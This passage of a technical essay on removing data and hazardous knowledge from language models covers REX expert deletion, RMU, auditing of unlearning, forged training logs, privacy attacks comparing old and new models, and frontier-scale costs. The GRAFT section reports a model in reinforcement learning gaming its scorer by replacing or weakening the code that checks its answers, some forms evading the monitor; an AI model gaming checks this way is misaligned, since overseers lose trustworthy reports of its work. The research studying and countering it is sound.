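The term "relocation" overstates what happened in four of the six settings, including the one with the best-known results. In those settings, the learning rate for the new experts was zero, so they remained slightly noisy copies of the old experts while training changed the router and the originals. The copies kept the knowledge as it decayed in the originals.

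### What the REX results show

After RMU, Qwen3.5 scored 80.8% on WMDP-Bio with the added experts and 32.4% without them. Deleting the experts changed its MMLU score by 2.9 points, but the final score was 5.2 points below the original model's. Most of that loss was in biology and health, where the score fell from 86.9% to 66.9%. Before RMU, deleting the experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score only from 81.8% to 62.9%.

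The added experts do hold something specific. On Intern-S2, a scientific model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, deleting them lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of old experts at random lowered it only to 78.9%. Putting the added experts back also gives the biosecurity laboratory a capable model. After the same fine-tuning, the full Qwen3.5 version scored 81.7% and the original scored 84.0%.

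REX's main advantage appeared after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. Its score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while RMU, the best of the nine other methods before fine-tuning, went from 44.1% to 78.3%. But the two models went through different processes. For REX, the researchers put the deleted experts back, fine-tuned the full model and deleted them again, which also removed whatever the router had sent to those experts. Only the developer can do this, because nobody else has the deleted experts. The table also shows the result when Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the released version directly, as a user would have to.

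| WMDP-Bio | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Experts deleted, no cleanup | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same, then fine-tuned directly | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the experts in place, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

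On two of the three models, direct fine-tuning brought the score back almost exactly to where it had been before the cleanup. Fine-tuning probably undid RMU, as it usually does, and left the effect of the deletion. That effect is about 20 points, which is useful but much smaller than the headline figure. Results were better for cybersecurity, where Qwen3.5 ended at 35.9% after direct fine-tuning and at 27.3%, close to guessing, by the developer's route.

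The fine-tuning data left out the life sciences, so we can learn little from these figures about an attacker who trains the released model on virology papers. Even a proof that the hazardous information was gone would not show that the model could resist such an attack. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a case in which a model that never used a dataset can still acquire the missing ability in one step of fine-tuning. How fast a model relearns depends both on what its current weights contain and on how training proceeds from them.

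REX also needs a collection of hazardous text to choose the experts and train the router. The safety team could assemble such a collection for virology. REX could not exactly remove the publisher's archive, because the frozen attention weights were trained on it during pretraining.

### Safin-1.5 and GRAFT

*Safin-1.5* (2026) applies REX to a model with 35 billion weights and uses one set of 16 added experts per layer for both biology and cybersecurity. It needed only about 40 million tokens of hazardous text. The results are close to those for Qwen3.5. The biology score was 36.2% after removal and 40.8% after the developer's own fine-tuning, but 64.0% when the team fine-tuned the reduced model directly. RMU alone ended at 81.7%. After a further round of safety training with the experts in place, the public version scored 43.7%. This shows that the method can withstand several rounds of updates,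 though the evidence comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also developed REX.

Gradient routing can also keep a finished model from learning unwanted behavior in later training. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model may learn to cheat on the scoring. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAFT, a method that adds two adapters to a frozen model. Answers that a monitor flags as cheating are used to train only one of the adapters, while all other answers are used to train both. At the end, the developer deletes the adapter trained on the flagged answers.

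They tested this on number puzzles, where Qwen3-8B had to return both a solution and the code that checks it. The monitor could detect only one form of cheating, replacing the check with one that always passes. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model stopped doing that but removed a rule from the check in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, deleting the adapter eliminated almost all cheating, including the forms the monitor could not detect. The model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than before the training. To achieve this, the researchers had to train the remaining adapter by itself on separate programming problems that offered no way to cheat. GRAFT removes only what the model learns after the adapters are in place, so it cannot remove the forum posts, the archive or the virology already in the base model.

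## Checking that a removal worked

After a removal, the developer has to convince someone else that it worked. Handing over the new weights isn't enough, because weights contain no record of the data that produced them.

### Why weights cannot prove that data was never used

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) points out that different data can lead to the same weights. In the toy model with two documents per batch, the news story (best value 4) and the forum post (best value 10) move the weight from 0 to 3.5. Two other documents, with best values of 6 and 8, would also move it from 0 to 3.5.

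A dishonest developer could fake a removal without changing the model. They could take the log of the original training run, replace each batch that contained the deleted record with one that produces nearly the same update, and present the altered log as proof of retraining. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and tried it on a small classifier of handwritten digits by drawing many random replacement batches and keeping the best one. With 1,000 images per batch, the forged weights differed from the real ones by only about $10^{-6}$. Large batches make forging easier because the average update varies less from batch to batch. They conclude that a developer can make auditable claims only about the procedure, not about the weights it produced.

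Forging may be easier to catch than this suggests. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared forging errors with the small rounding differences that appear when an honest developer repeats a step. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest one in two of the three number formats tested, and at least 100 times in the least precise. But when the forger replaced a single example in a batch of 100, as in the removal of one forum post, the error in the least precise format was sometimes about as small as an honest one.

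Rerunning the step on the original type of hardware with deterministic settings solves the problem, because a truthful log then produces exactly zero error. On a different GPU, a truthful log produces some error, and an auditor who sets the limit too low could reject it. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that examples that very closely imitate a given record are extremely rare, so a forger would need odd-looking data that an auditor could notice. The proof treats data as points in a continuous space, and it isn't clear how well it applies to text.

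### What an outside auditor needs

For exact removal, the auditor should ask for:

- the request, and the list of document identifiers that the developer drew up from it, including copies
- the original training log, with a hash that someone outside the company has held since before the request
- hashes of the starting checkpoint, the data before and after deletion, and the final weights and optimizer state
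- the code, software versions and hardware settings
- the means to rerun parts of the replay
- deletion records for the training files, backups, caches and affected checkpoints

An outsider should hold the hash of the log because, as Abdullah X warns, hashes give no protection against an operator who controls both a file and its recorded hash. Depositing the hash early also makes the log much harder to forge. The replay has to use the original batches with blanks in place of the deleted documents, so the developer can't choose convenient replacements. These precautions don't help if the developer falsified the log during the original training.

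Auditors rarely have the resources to repeat a whole run, and checking steps at random can easily miss a forgery. If a forger altered one step out of 10,000, an auditor who reruns 100 random steps has a 1% chance of finding it. The auditor should start with the steps that used batches containing the deleted documents, which are listed in the deposited log.

A bit-for-bit match between the replay and the reference run doesn't fully prove that a removal worked. In Abdullah X's tests, the two runs shared most of their code, so a bug could have affected both in the same way. The replay also used a copy of the data without the deleted rows, so a match doesn't show that the developer deleted those rows from backups and caches. If the model was trained in shards or as separate experts, the auditor also needs the logs of the other parts to confirm that none of them trained on the deleted data.

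### Recall of removed facts and survival of related ones

Localized removal and approximate unlearning need tests of the model's behaviour. The developer should choose the tests and pass marks before the removal. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model can pass one criterion and fail another, so a developer who chooses afterwards can report only the flattering results.

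Testing can start with facts that appear only in the forget set, such as an exclusive detail in the publisher's article. Testers need to ask about each fact before the removal too, because the model may never have learned it. They should also vary the wording. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which rephrasing the questions raised an unlearned model's score tenfold. Scoring can also miss information that the model still reveals. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning", in which standard scores fall almost to zero although the answers still contain the sensitive information in other words. A pass therefore shows only that testers did not detect the facts with these prompts and this scoring method.

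The testers then ask the model about related facts that are also in the retained data, such as events that several newspapers reported. If it still answers correctly, the developer has not simply broken it or taught it to refuse the whole subject. Passing this test is not evidence that the removed facts are gone, because an untouched model would pass too. A lower score is not always a fault, since a model retrained without the archive might also answer fewer of these questions correctly.

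### Membership inference

A membership inference test checks whether the model's outputs still mark the removed texts as training data, compared with similar texts it never trained on. The usual score, called AUC, is the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen removed text as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen unseen one. The target is the score of a model retrained without the removed texts, rather than the 0.5 that guessing would give. As the MSA results showed, a score much lower than the retrained model's can reveal that the texts were removed.

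For a single person, the test is very imprecise. If there are $n$ removed texts and many unseen ones, and the model treats both alike, the score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{12n}}$$

With the woman's eight posts, this is 0.10, so any score between about 0.3 and 0.7 is compatible with guessing. With the publisher's 8,000 articles, it is 0.003, so a pass is some evidence that the articles are no longer detectable in the model, at least by this method. A better attack might still detect them, and the model may still output facts from articles that can't be detected.

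### Comparison with retrained models at small scale

The developer can test the removal procedure on models small enough to retrain. They train one small model on all the data and another without the forget set, apply the removal to the first, and compare the two.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) turns this idea into a stricter test. In each run, the auditor's program secretly chooses half of a set of candidate batches. The developer's procedure trains a model on the chosen batches and the retained data, then removes the chosen batches. The auditor uses the resulting model to guess which candidate batches were in the training data. Guesses that are reliably better than chance give a minimum value for $\varepsilon$, the number that limits how far the results of removal and retraining can differ.

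| Minimum $\varepsilon$ | Small images | Shakespeare text |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on retained data only | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent, then retained data | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Correction using second derivatives | 142.5 | 4.18 |

An $\varepsilon$ of 16 already allows some outcomes to be almost nine million times more likely after removal than after retraining, so most of these results are clear failures. The correction using second derivatives did worst on images. It has a mathematical proof, but the proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Gradient ascent failed badly on images but left almost no detectable trace on text, so a result on one kind of data may not hold for another.

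The audit can show that a removal failed, but not that it succeeded. One method with a valid proof had a minimum near zero even when Sarmasarkar and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 100{,}000$, which is practically no guarantee. The audit also took 60 rounds of training and removal for each method in the table, so a pass is evidence about the procedure on a small model, and the large one may behave differently.

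### Elicitation tests and their budget

In an elicitation test, how quickly fine-tuning restores removed knowledge depends heavily on the budget. GRAM's mild test, for example, can't show how well the model would withstand an attack as large as the one on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

Besides the number of tokens, the reported budget should include the source of the text, the number of steps and the number of learning rates tried, because one badly chosen setting can make a weak removal look strong. Testers should fine-tune on ordinary text as well as text on the removed subject, since fine-tuning with no life-science data was enough to undo most of RMU's effect on Qwen3.5. Reporting scores at several budgets also shows whether the knowledge was still returning when the testers stopped.

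Evaluators also need to run the same tests on a filtered or retrained model, because any capable model can learn virology from enough virology papers. If both models learn at the same rate, the removal left no detectable head start at that budget. This is useful evidence for the safety team, but an attacker with more data might still succeed.

### How reliable the metrics are

Dorna and colleagues tested the metrics themselves. They trained 30 small models on a set of invented facts and 30 without them, then measured how well each metric distinguished the two groups, which they called faithfulness. They also tested each metric's robustness by compressing the weights or fine-tuning the models on the removed facts. They cite a model that passed a privacy metric but failed it after compression alone, so developers who plan to release a compressed version should test that version.

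*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) extended the comparison to 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models. The table shows seven of the metrics. The best possible score on both measures is 1, and a faithfulness score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Metric | What it measures | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | Word overlap with the reference answer | 0.72 | 0.33 |
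| Truth Ratio | Probabilities of right and wrong answers | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Extraction strength | How much of a text the model needs to complete the rest | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Min-K | Membership, from a text's least likely tokens | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| CKA | Similarity of activations to a retrained model's | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Logit lens | Answers decoded from the middle layers | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| UDS | Facts recoverable from the activations | 0.97 | 0.93 |

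ROUGE is a common metric but among the weakest. Truth Ratio separates the two groups well, but its result for an unlearned model often no longer holds after the model is fine-tuned.

UDS, the unlearning depth score, is Lee and colleagues' own metric. They copy the unlearned model's activations into the original model, one layer at a time. If the original can still produce the removed fact, those activations still carry it. They then repeat this with a retrained model's activations. If $\Delta_l$ is the average fall in the log-probability of the fact's tokens after copying layer $l$, the share erased at that layer is

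$$\frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unlearned}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{retrained}}}$$

limited to between 0 and 1. The final score averages this over the layers where the fact matters, giving more weight to those where it matters most.

UDS requires both the original model and a retrained one, so it is better suited to small-scale trials than to a frontier model. Lee and colleagues also changed the formula for robustness before ranking their own metric first. They had a sound reason, since the old formula didn't penalise scores that fell only because compression had damaged the model's writing. The comparison used one set of invented authors and a model with 1 billion weights. Metrics for models that handle images as well as text have the same two weaknesses, according to *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026).

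### What the old and new models reveal together

Even exact removal can expose the deleted data to someone who kept the old model, because comparing it with the new one can reveal what the developer removed. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with classifiers. For one type that generalised well, a standard membership test on the old model did little better than guessing, but comparing the two models' outputs raised the AUC to 0.89. The woman's request could therefore reveal that she had posted in a patients' forum.

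In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) recovered deleted text in a similar way. They fine-tuned two language models, then repeated the fine-tuning without 10% of the data. The attacker knew the start of each deleted text and could see the token probabilities of both versions of each model. The table shows how often the attacker recovered the rest word for word.

| Deleted data | Language model | New model only | Old model only | Both |
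|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented authors | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

On synthetic medical records, where the attacker might know a patient's name and date of birth, the rate rose from 14% with the old model to 21% with both models. The new model alone revealed none of the records.

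The removal worked, since an attacker could recover almost nothing from the new models alone. In most rows, the old model alone accounts for more than half of what the attacker recovered. All these texts came from fine-tuning, and removing eight posts from trillions of pretraining tokens would probably make a much smaller difference between the old and new models.

The evidence for batching requests as a defence is poor. Chen and colleagues' attack still worked when several records were removed at once, and Wu and colleagues found that the amount of deleted data made little difference. Batching also uses up part of the month that the GDPR allows. Adding unrelated text during the retraining, ten times as much as the developer had deleted, only slightly reduced recovery and more than doubled the computation.

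Limiting access to output probabilities looks more promising. Wu and colleagues' method needs them, so it would not work directly against a service that returns only text. Chen and colleagues' attack on classifiers failed when only the predicted label was published, but still worked when the label was published with its confidence. Limiting access would hurt customers who use probabilities to rank answers or judge how certain a model is.

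Adding noise during training protected the classifiers, but it worked badly for language models. When there was enough noise to cancel most of the advantage of having both models, the new model was barely better on the retained data than before fine-tuning. The noise also didn't reduce what can be learned from the old model alone.

None of these defences helps once the developer has published the weights. People can keep, copy and fine-tune what they downloaded, and the developer can't delete those copies. Publishing a corrected version also lets them compare the two models. Releasing the correction is probably still worthwhile, because otherwise new users will keep downloading the old version. But a developer who expects removal requests should handle as many as possible before publishing the weights, or keep the model on its own servers.

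### Sign-off checklists

For the forum posts:

- The forget set includes all eight posts and the replies that quote them.
- The developer has told the woman whether the removal is exact, localized or approximate.
- For exact removal, an outsider has rerun the steps that originally used her posts. Otherwise, testers have asked about facts found only in the posts, in several wordings, before and after.
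- The developer has deleted the posts from training files, search indexes and caches, and has a date for deleting them from backups.
- Nobody outside the company can still query the old model.

For the newspaper archive:

- The forget set includes syndicated copies, translations and text generated from the articles.
- Logs show that no remaining shard, expert or base model trained on any of these, or the developer has told the publisher that the removal is not exact.
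- Testers have tried many times to extract each of a sample of articles, since the Munich court required only one matching output per song.
- The model still knows events that other newspapers reported independently.
- The developer has replaced every derived model that it controls and told the publisher about downloads it cannot recall.

For virology:

- The safety team set the pass marks before testing.
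- Outside testers used the exact version planned for release, after its last fine-tuning and compression.
- The elicitation report gives the full budget, scores at several points and the same scores for a filtered model.
- Testers have checked medicine and the rest of biology subject by subject.
- The weights with the virology knowledge have never been public, and the developer has a record of who at the laboratory can use them.

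## Comparing costs for a frontier-scale model

A developer pays to make data removable before anyone asks for a removal, and recoups that money only if a request would otherwise require retraining the model from scratch. The comparison therefore starts with the price of a full training run.

### The price of one full run

Developers rarely publish what their largest models cost to train. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI development, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million hours on H100 processors and cost about $490 million. That is almost 180 times the cost of training Olmo 3's larger model. The estimate relies on xAI's often vague public statements, so the true cost could be quite different.

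Newer models may have cost more. In a study of 45 frontier models, Epoch AI found that the cost of the final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 each year. If that trend held, a run one year after Grok 4 would cost about $1.2 billion. However, Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, though the database has cost estimates for only some models. Let $C$ be the cost of one full run, assumed to be $500 million.

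Running 246 million processor-hours of work on 100,000 processors would take about 102 days. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. It could finish in 15 days, but only if the work divided perfectly across the processors and the developer used the site for nothing else.

A run on this scale is still a small part of what a frontier developer spends. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including only about $500 million on the final runs of released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, none of which a rerun has to repeat. Budgets have grown since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third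 quarter of 2026 alone.

### Lifetime cost

Compared with training a model and never removing anything, a design that allows removal adds

$$\text{lifetime cost} = T + S + nR$$

where $T$ is the extra cost of training, $S$ the extra cost of serving and storage over the model's life, $n$ the number of removal batches and $R$ the cost of each batch. A developer who simply retrains has no $T$ or $S$, but pays $C$ every time. Preparing is cheaper when

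$$n > \frac{T+S}{C-R}$$

Serving is the easiest of these costs to underestimate. Epoch AI infers from press reports that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on running its models for users in 2025. At that rate, a design that makes serving 19% more expensive adds $C$ a year. Twenty shards, each with a full-sized model, would add about $51 billion a year, enough for more than 100 full training runs. Sharding all of pretraining this way can't make financial sense for a popular chatbot, however many deletion requests arrive.

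Storage adds little to the cost. Storing 100 checkpoints of a hypothetical model with a trillion weights would cost about $23,000 a month, at the ten bytes per weight used earlier.

Filtering adds little to $T$. At the per-token cost that O'Brien and colleagues' filter would have had, screening 50 trillion tokens would cost about $530,000, or 0.1% of $C$. A larger and more accurate classifier would cost more.

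In the table, ≈ marks an estimate, usually one scaled up from a far smaller model. The costs per removal leave out testing and any fine-tuning that the developer has to repeat.

| Design | Extra training cost | Cost per removal | Serving cost | Finest unit removable | Guarantee | Largest scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, then retraining | None | $C$ | No change | Document | Exact | Any size |
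| 20 random shards | ≈ None | ≈ 0.05$C$ for one document, ≈ $C$ for 60 or more | ≈ 20 times | Document | Exact | 1.5 billion weights, fine-tuning only |
| Replay on one type of cluster | ≈ 0.02$C$ | ≈ 0.5$C$ for one document, ≈ $C$ for 100 or more | No change | Document | Exact | 2.8 billion weights, further training only |
| Filtered base with adapters | ≈ 0.01$C$ | ≈ None | ≈ No change | Adapter, or slice of one | Exact for data that only adapters trained on | 5 billion weights |
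| Datastore | ≈ None | ≈ None | Search and longer prompts | Document | Exact if the model never trained on it | 6.9 billion weights, given the right passage |
| One expert per source | ≈ None | ≈ None | ≈ No change to 2.9 times | Source with its own expert | Exact if no other part trained on it | 37 billion weights |
| Sinks | ≈ None | ≈ None | Choosing a mask | Source defined in advance | Localized | 1 billion weights |
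| GRAM | ≈ None | ≈ None | Up to 10% more feed-forward weights per active module | Labelled topic | Localized | 5 billion weights |
| Approximate unlearning | None | ≈ Under 0.001$C$ | No change | Any chosen text | Approximate | 35 billion weights |

The cost range for separate experts is wide because it depends on which model they are compared with. The model by Shi and colleagues uses 20 billion weights for each token, compared with 7 billion in the public model they started from. A developer who would have built a mixture-of-experts model anyway might pay nothing extra.

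### A thousand scattered records

Suppose 1,000 people each ask the developer to remove one record, and the records lie at random points in a single pass through the pretraining data.

With 20 shards, each shard holds about 50 of the records, so the developer has to retrain all 20 shards. Dividing each shard into 50 slices saves less than 0.1% of the work, because at least one of those 50 or so records almost always falls in the first few slices. Replay repeats $1{,}000/1{,}001$ of the run on average, or 99.9%. Avoiding the other 0.1% saves about $500,000, much less than the roughly $10 million that deterministic training would add to the cost of the original run.

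Abdullah X measured this on a small scale. One test removed a random 5% of the records from further training of a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The first removed record came at step 2 of 1,266, so the replay took almost as long as the original training (3,136 seconds compared with 3,183). Even removing 1% of the records from late in a smaller model's training meant repeating 41% of the steps, because the nearest clean checkpoint was some distance before the first removed record.

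| | One request at a time | All 1,000 together |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 1,000$C$ | $C$ |
| Replay | ≈ 500$C$ | ≈ $C$ |
| 20 shards, without slices | ≈ 50$C$ | ≈ $C$ |
| Leaving the records out of the next model | | ≈ None |

If the developer already plans to train a new model from scratch, the only extra work in leaving out 1,000 records is finding them. This is probably the cheapest way to remove them exactly, and it becomes more attractive as the old model ages. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year, with a plausible range from a half to a sixth. A year after the original run, the developer could therefore train an equally good model from scratch with about a third of the compute. Replay has to use the old methods, so by then it's worth doing only if it repeats less than about a third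 of the run.

The new model has to start from fresh weights. It also can't use text the old model wrote, unless the developer can show that the removed records didn't influence it. The developer also needs a list of what to exclude, because a web crawler may collect the same forum posts again.

The old model still contains the records, so the developer also has to retire it and everything derived from it once the replacement is ready. Until then, the developer can delete the records from search indexes and caches, filter outputs and try approximate unlearning. None of these makes the removal exact, and a regulator may not accept a removal date several months away.

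### The publisher's archive

An archive of 100,000 articles, mixed into the rest of pretraining, costs as much to remove as the personal records, for the same reasons.

Setting the archive apart changes this, though fine-tuning complicates the sum. If the archive fills the last 5% of pretraining, replay repeats that part and all later training. In Olmo 3's run, the stages after pretraining took nine of the 56 days. With the same proportions, the removal would cost

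$$0.05 \times \frac{47}{56}\,C + \frac{9}{56}\,C \approx 0.2\,C$$

or about $100 million, most of it for fine-tuning. That beats training an equally good new model after one year, which would take about a third of the original compute, but not after two years, when it would take about a ninth. Dropping a separate expert can also require $80 million of repeated fine-tuning, if the developer fine-tuned the merged model with that expert in place. The developer can avoid both bills by adding the archive after fine-tuning, in an adapter or a datastore.

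A datastore isn't free to run, but the developer pays for the searches and longer prompts only when somebody asks about the news.

How likely must a removal be to justify late placement? Suppose finding the copies and moving the archive costs 1% of $C$, and the developer would otherwise have to rerun everything. Preparation then saves money if the chance of one removal during the model's life is above

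$$\frac{0.01\,C}{C-0.2\,C} = 1.25\%$$

A licence with an end date easily meets that threshold, and a pending lawsuit might too. But if the publisher would accept waiting for the next model, the developer would not have paid for a rerun anyway, so preparing for removal saves no money on compute and only allows the data to be removed sooner.

### Virology for vetted users

For the virology request, the safety team knows before training that it wants two versions of the model, one with virology and one without. Training both from scratch costs an extra $C$. At $500 million, that would be about 5% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter, so Anthropic's description of such a cost as "prohibitive" seems too strong for two versions. The description is more plausible for five versions, or for models that cost several times as much as Grok 4.

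The developer can avoid most of the extra compute by training one filtered base model, then training a copy of it further on the virology text. Together, the two stages take about as much pretraining as one model trained on everything. Roland and colleagues tested this method in their 800-million-weight experiment, using a separate copy for each hazardous topic, and the method performed about as well as filtering. At Olmo 3's proportions, fine-tuning the second version would add about 0.16$C$.

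They object to separate copies because each one needs its own servers. The biosecurity laboratory may send only a few questions an hour, but its copy needs enough processors to hold the whole model at all times. An adapter or a GRAM module lets both groups share the same servers. In GRAM's larger tests, the public version ran no more weights than an ordinary model, because the shared part of each feed-forward layer was the same size. Only the laboratory's queries would use the added module. Because the same machines also serve the public, the developer has to prevent everyone else from accessing that module.

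If the labels are good and there is only one topic, an adapter on a filtered base is the simpler choice, provided it can hold enough virology to satisfy the laboratory. If it can't, the separate copy is worth the extra processors.

A developer who had not prepared for data removal would need a second training run on filtered data. REX takes a tiny fraction of that compute, but much of the removed ability came back when researchers fine-tuned the reduced model directly. If the hazard is serious, saving $500 million by using REX would not justify the risk of that ability returning in a public version with downloadable weights.

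### What the formula leaves out

Roland and colleagues argue that the competing aims of such designs can't be reduced to one number, and the formula illustrates the problem because it has no term for quality. Compute ratios help a little by expressing lost quality in dollars. SGTM's 5% penalty on general knowledge, for example, corresponds to about $25 million of training at this scale. But the developer could lose far more than that if customers leave for a slightly better model.

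The comparison also omits the large cost of engineering. Developers test their methods on many smaller models before a final run, and a new design can make some of those results useless. Repeating a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 research computing, excluding final runs, would have cost about $450 million, nearly as much as all its final runs that year. Surprises like GRAM's jump in virology performance at 5 billion weights, which was caused by a software change and settings carried over from smaller runs, make such repetition likely.

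The developer can also guess wrong about what people will want removed. Let $q$ be the share of removal batches that concern only data the developer set apart. The lifetime cost becomes

$$T + S + n\left[qR + (1-q)C\right]$$

With $T+S=0.05C$, $R$ close to zero and two batches, preparation saves money only if $q$ is above 2.5%. That threshold is low, but a batch that includes even one record from the base still costs $C$, so the developer should handle requests that involve the base separately from those that don't. For topics, adding more modules is a possible hedge. When Roland and colleagues raised the number of removable topics in their children's stories from 4 to 20, without increasing the total amount of text in them, the model kept its performance on the topics left switched on, but removal became slightly less complete. Its performance on general stories stayed at a compute ratio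 of about 0.88, a noticeable loss.

A deadline can matter more than these costs. The GDPR gives a developer one month to respond to a request, but a training run on 100,000 processors takes more than three months. An output filter is inexpensive and can be ready much sooner, so it is a sensible stopgap for a model on the developer's own servers. However, Anthropic acknowledges that current classifiers and refusal training are hard to make robust without making the model worse at harmless requests.

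### Whether to prepare at all

A frontier developer could reasonably decide not to prepare for data removal. Its models don't stay current for long, and it can leave out of the next one whatever data people have objected to. If a court ordered immediate retraining, the developer could afford it. Preparation adds to the cost of every model, including those that never receive an expensive removal request, and it may make them worse. Developers can also offer vetted access without removal, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic helped develop GRAM but still isn't sure it will ever use it.

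This argument is convincing about sharding, hardware-independent replay, and personal records scattered through pretraining, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. Even waiting for the next model requires knowing which documents to leave out and which synthetic data came from them. That depends on records made during the first run, which cost very little to keep.

An order could also cost a company more than the price of a rerun. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about $4.5 billion, according to the reports Epoch AI used. If a company with that revenue had to withdraw its only competitive model for 102 days, it could lose up to $1.3 billion in sales, more than twice $C$. It would lose less if customers accepted another of its models, but those may have been trained on the same data.

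Developers can foresee some removals. A licence may have a known end date two years away, and the safety team decides whether to remove virology knowledge from the public version. With open weights, the developer has to remove the data before release because nobody can recall the copies. In these cases, separating the data in advance looks worth the money, as long as the developer chooses designs that don't affect the rest of the training.

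### Choosing a combination

No single design handles all three requests well, but a developer can combine several in one model. The base trains on filtered data without the archive or virology, a datastore holds the archive, and an adapter or a separate copy gives the laboratory its virology. The forum posts stay in the base, with a record of where they are. A developer can reach a similar combination for other data by working through these steps:

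1. Record each document's source, copies, training batches and descendants, whatever else the design includes.
2. Leave out data that adds little and will probably attract requests, such as sites that mainly list personal details.
3. Put collections that people mostly consult for facts in a datastore. If the model has to learn from a collection, use an adapter, or an expert if there are tens of billions of tokens. Search the base's data for copies before training.
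4. For a hazardous topic, filter the base and test whether an adapter can hold the knowledge that trusted users need. If many labels are missing, or users need several topics at once, compare GRAM with filtering on small models first.
5. Train on everything else in the ordinary way. Save a checkpoint before any block of data that may have to go, and write down the reference run for a later removal.
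6. When a request arrives, find every part of the model that trained on the data. If only removable parts did, delete them and repeat any fine-tuning that used them.
7. If the base also trained on the data, compare the cost of replay with that of an equally good new model. Replay will usually win only if the data came late and the model is recent.
8. If replay costs too much, exclude the data from the next model and give the requester a date. Until then, use filters or approximate unlearning, and tell the requester that these are temporary.
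9. If a court or regulator won't accept the delay, withdraw the affected model and start its replacement early.
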